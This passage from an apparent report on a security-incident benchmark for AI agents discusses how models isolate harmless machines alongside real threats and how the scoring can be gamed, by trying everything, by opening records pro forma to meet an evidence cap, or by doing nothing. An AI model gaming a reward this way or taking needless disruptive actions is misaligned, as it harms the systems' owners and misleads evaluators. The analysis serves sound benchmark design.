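Every model identified the real threat when it acted, but most also acted against something harmless in more than half of their episodes. These models are old too, so the reward will stay relevant longer than the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made wrong containments in the fewest episodes and earned the lowest reward. A correct containment earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.5, so isolating the right machine and a harmless one still earns 0.5. The reward also caps the total penalty for wrong actions and includes no penalty for letting the attacker continue. Barnes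 acknowledges that a model can earn a high reward by trying everything and advises against using the total reward to decide whether an agent is ready for use.

In a preliminary experiment, Barnes trained Qwen3-4B on this reward, scoring its components separately. The trained model still made a wrong containment in 70% of episodes.

If the designer instead capped actions taken without prior evidence, an agent could meet the cap by opening one record about each machine before isolating it, because the measure checks only that the agent fetched the evidence. DeepSeek 3.2 checked evidence before acting most often and still acted wrongly in 65% of episodes. A cap on wrong containments would be more direct, and it is possible in a simulator because the designer knows which machines the attacker controls. It would need to be combined with a penalty for leaving the attacker in place, or the agent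 could meet the cap by doing nothing.
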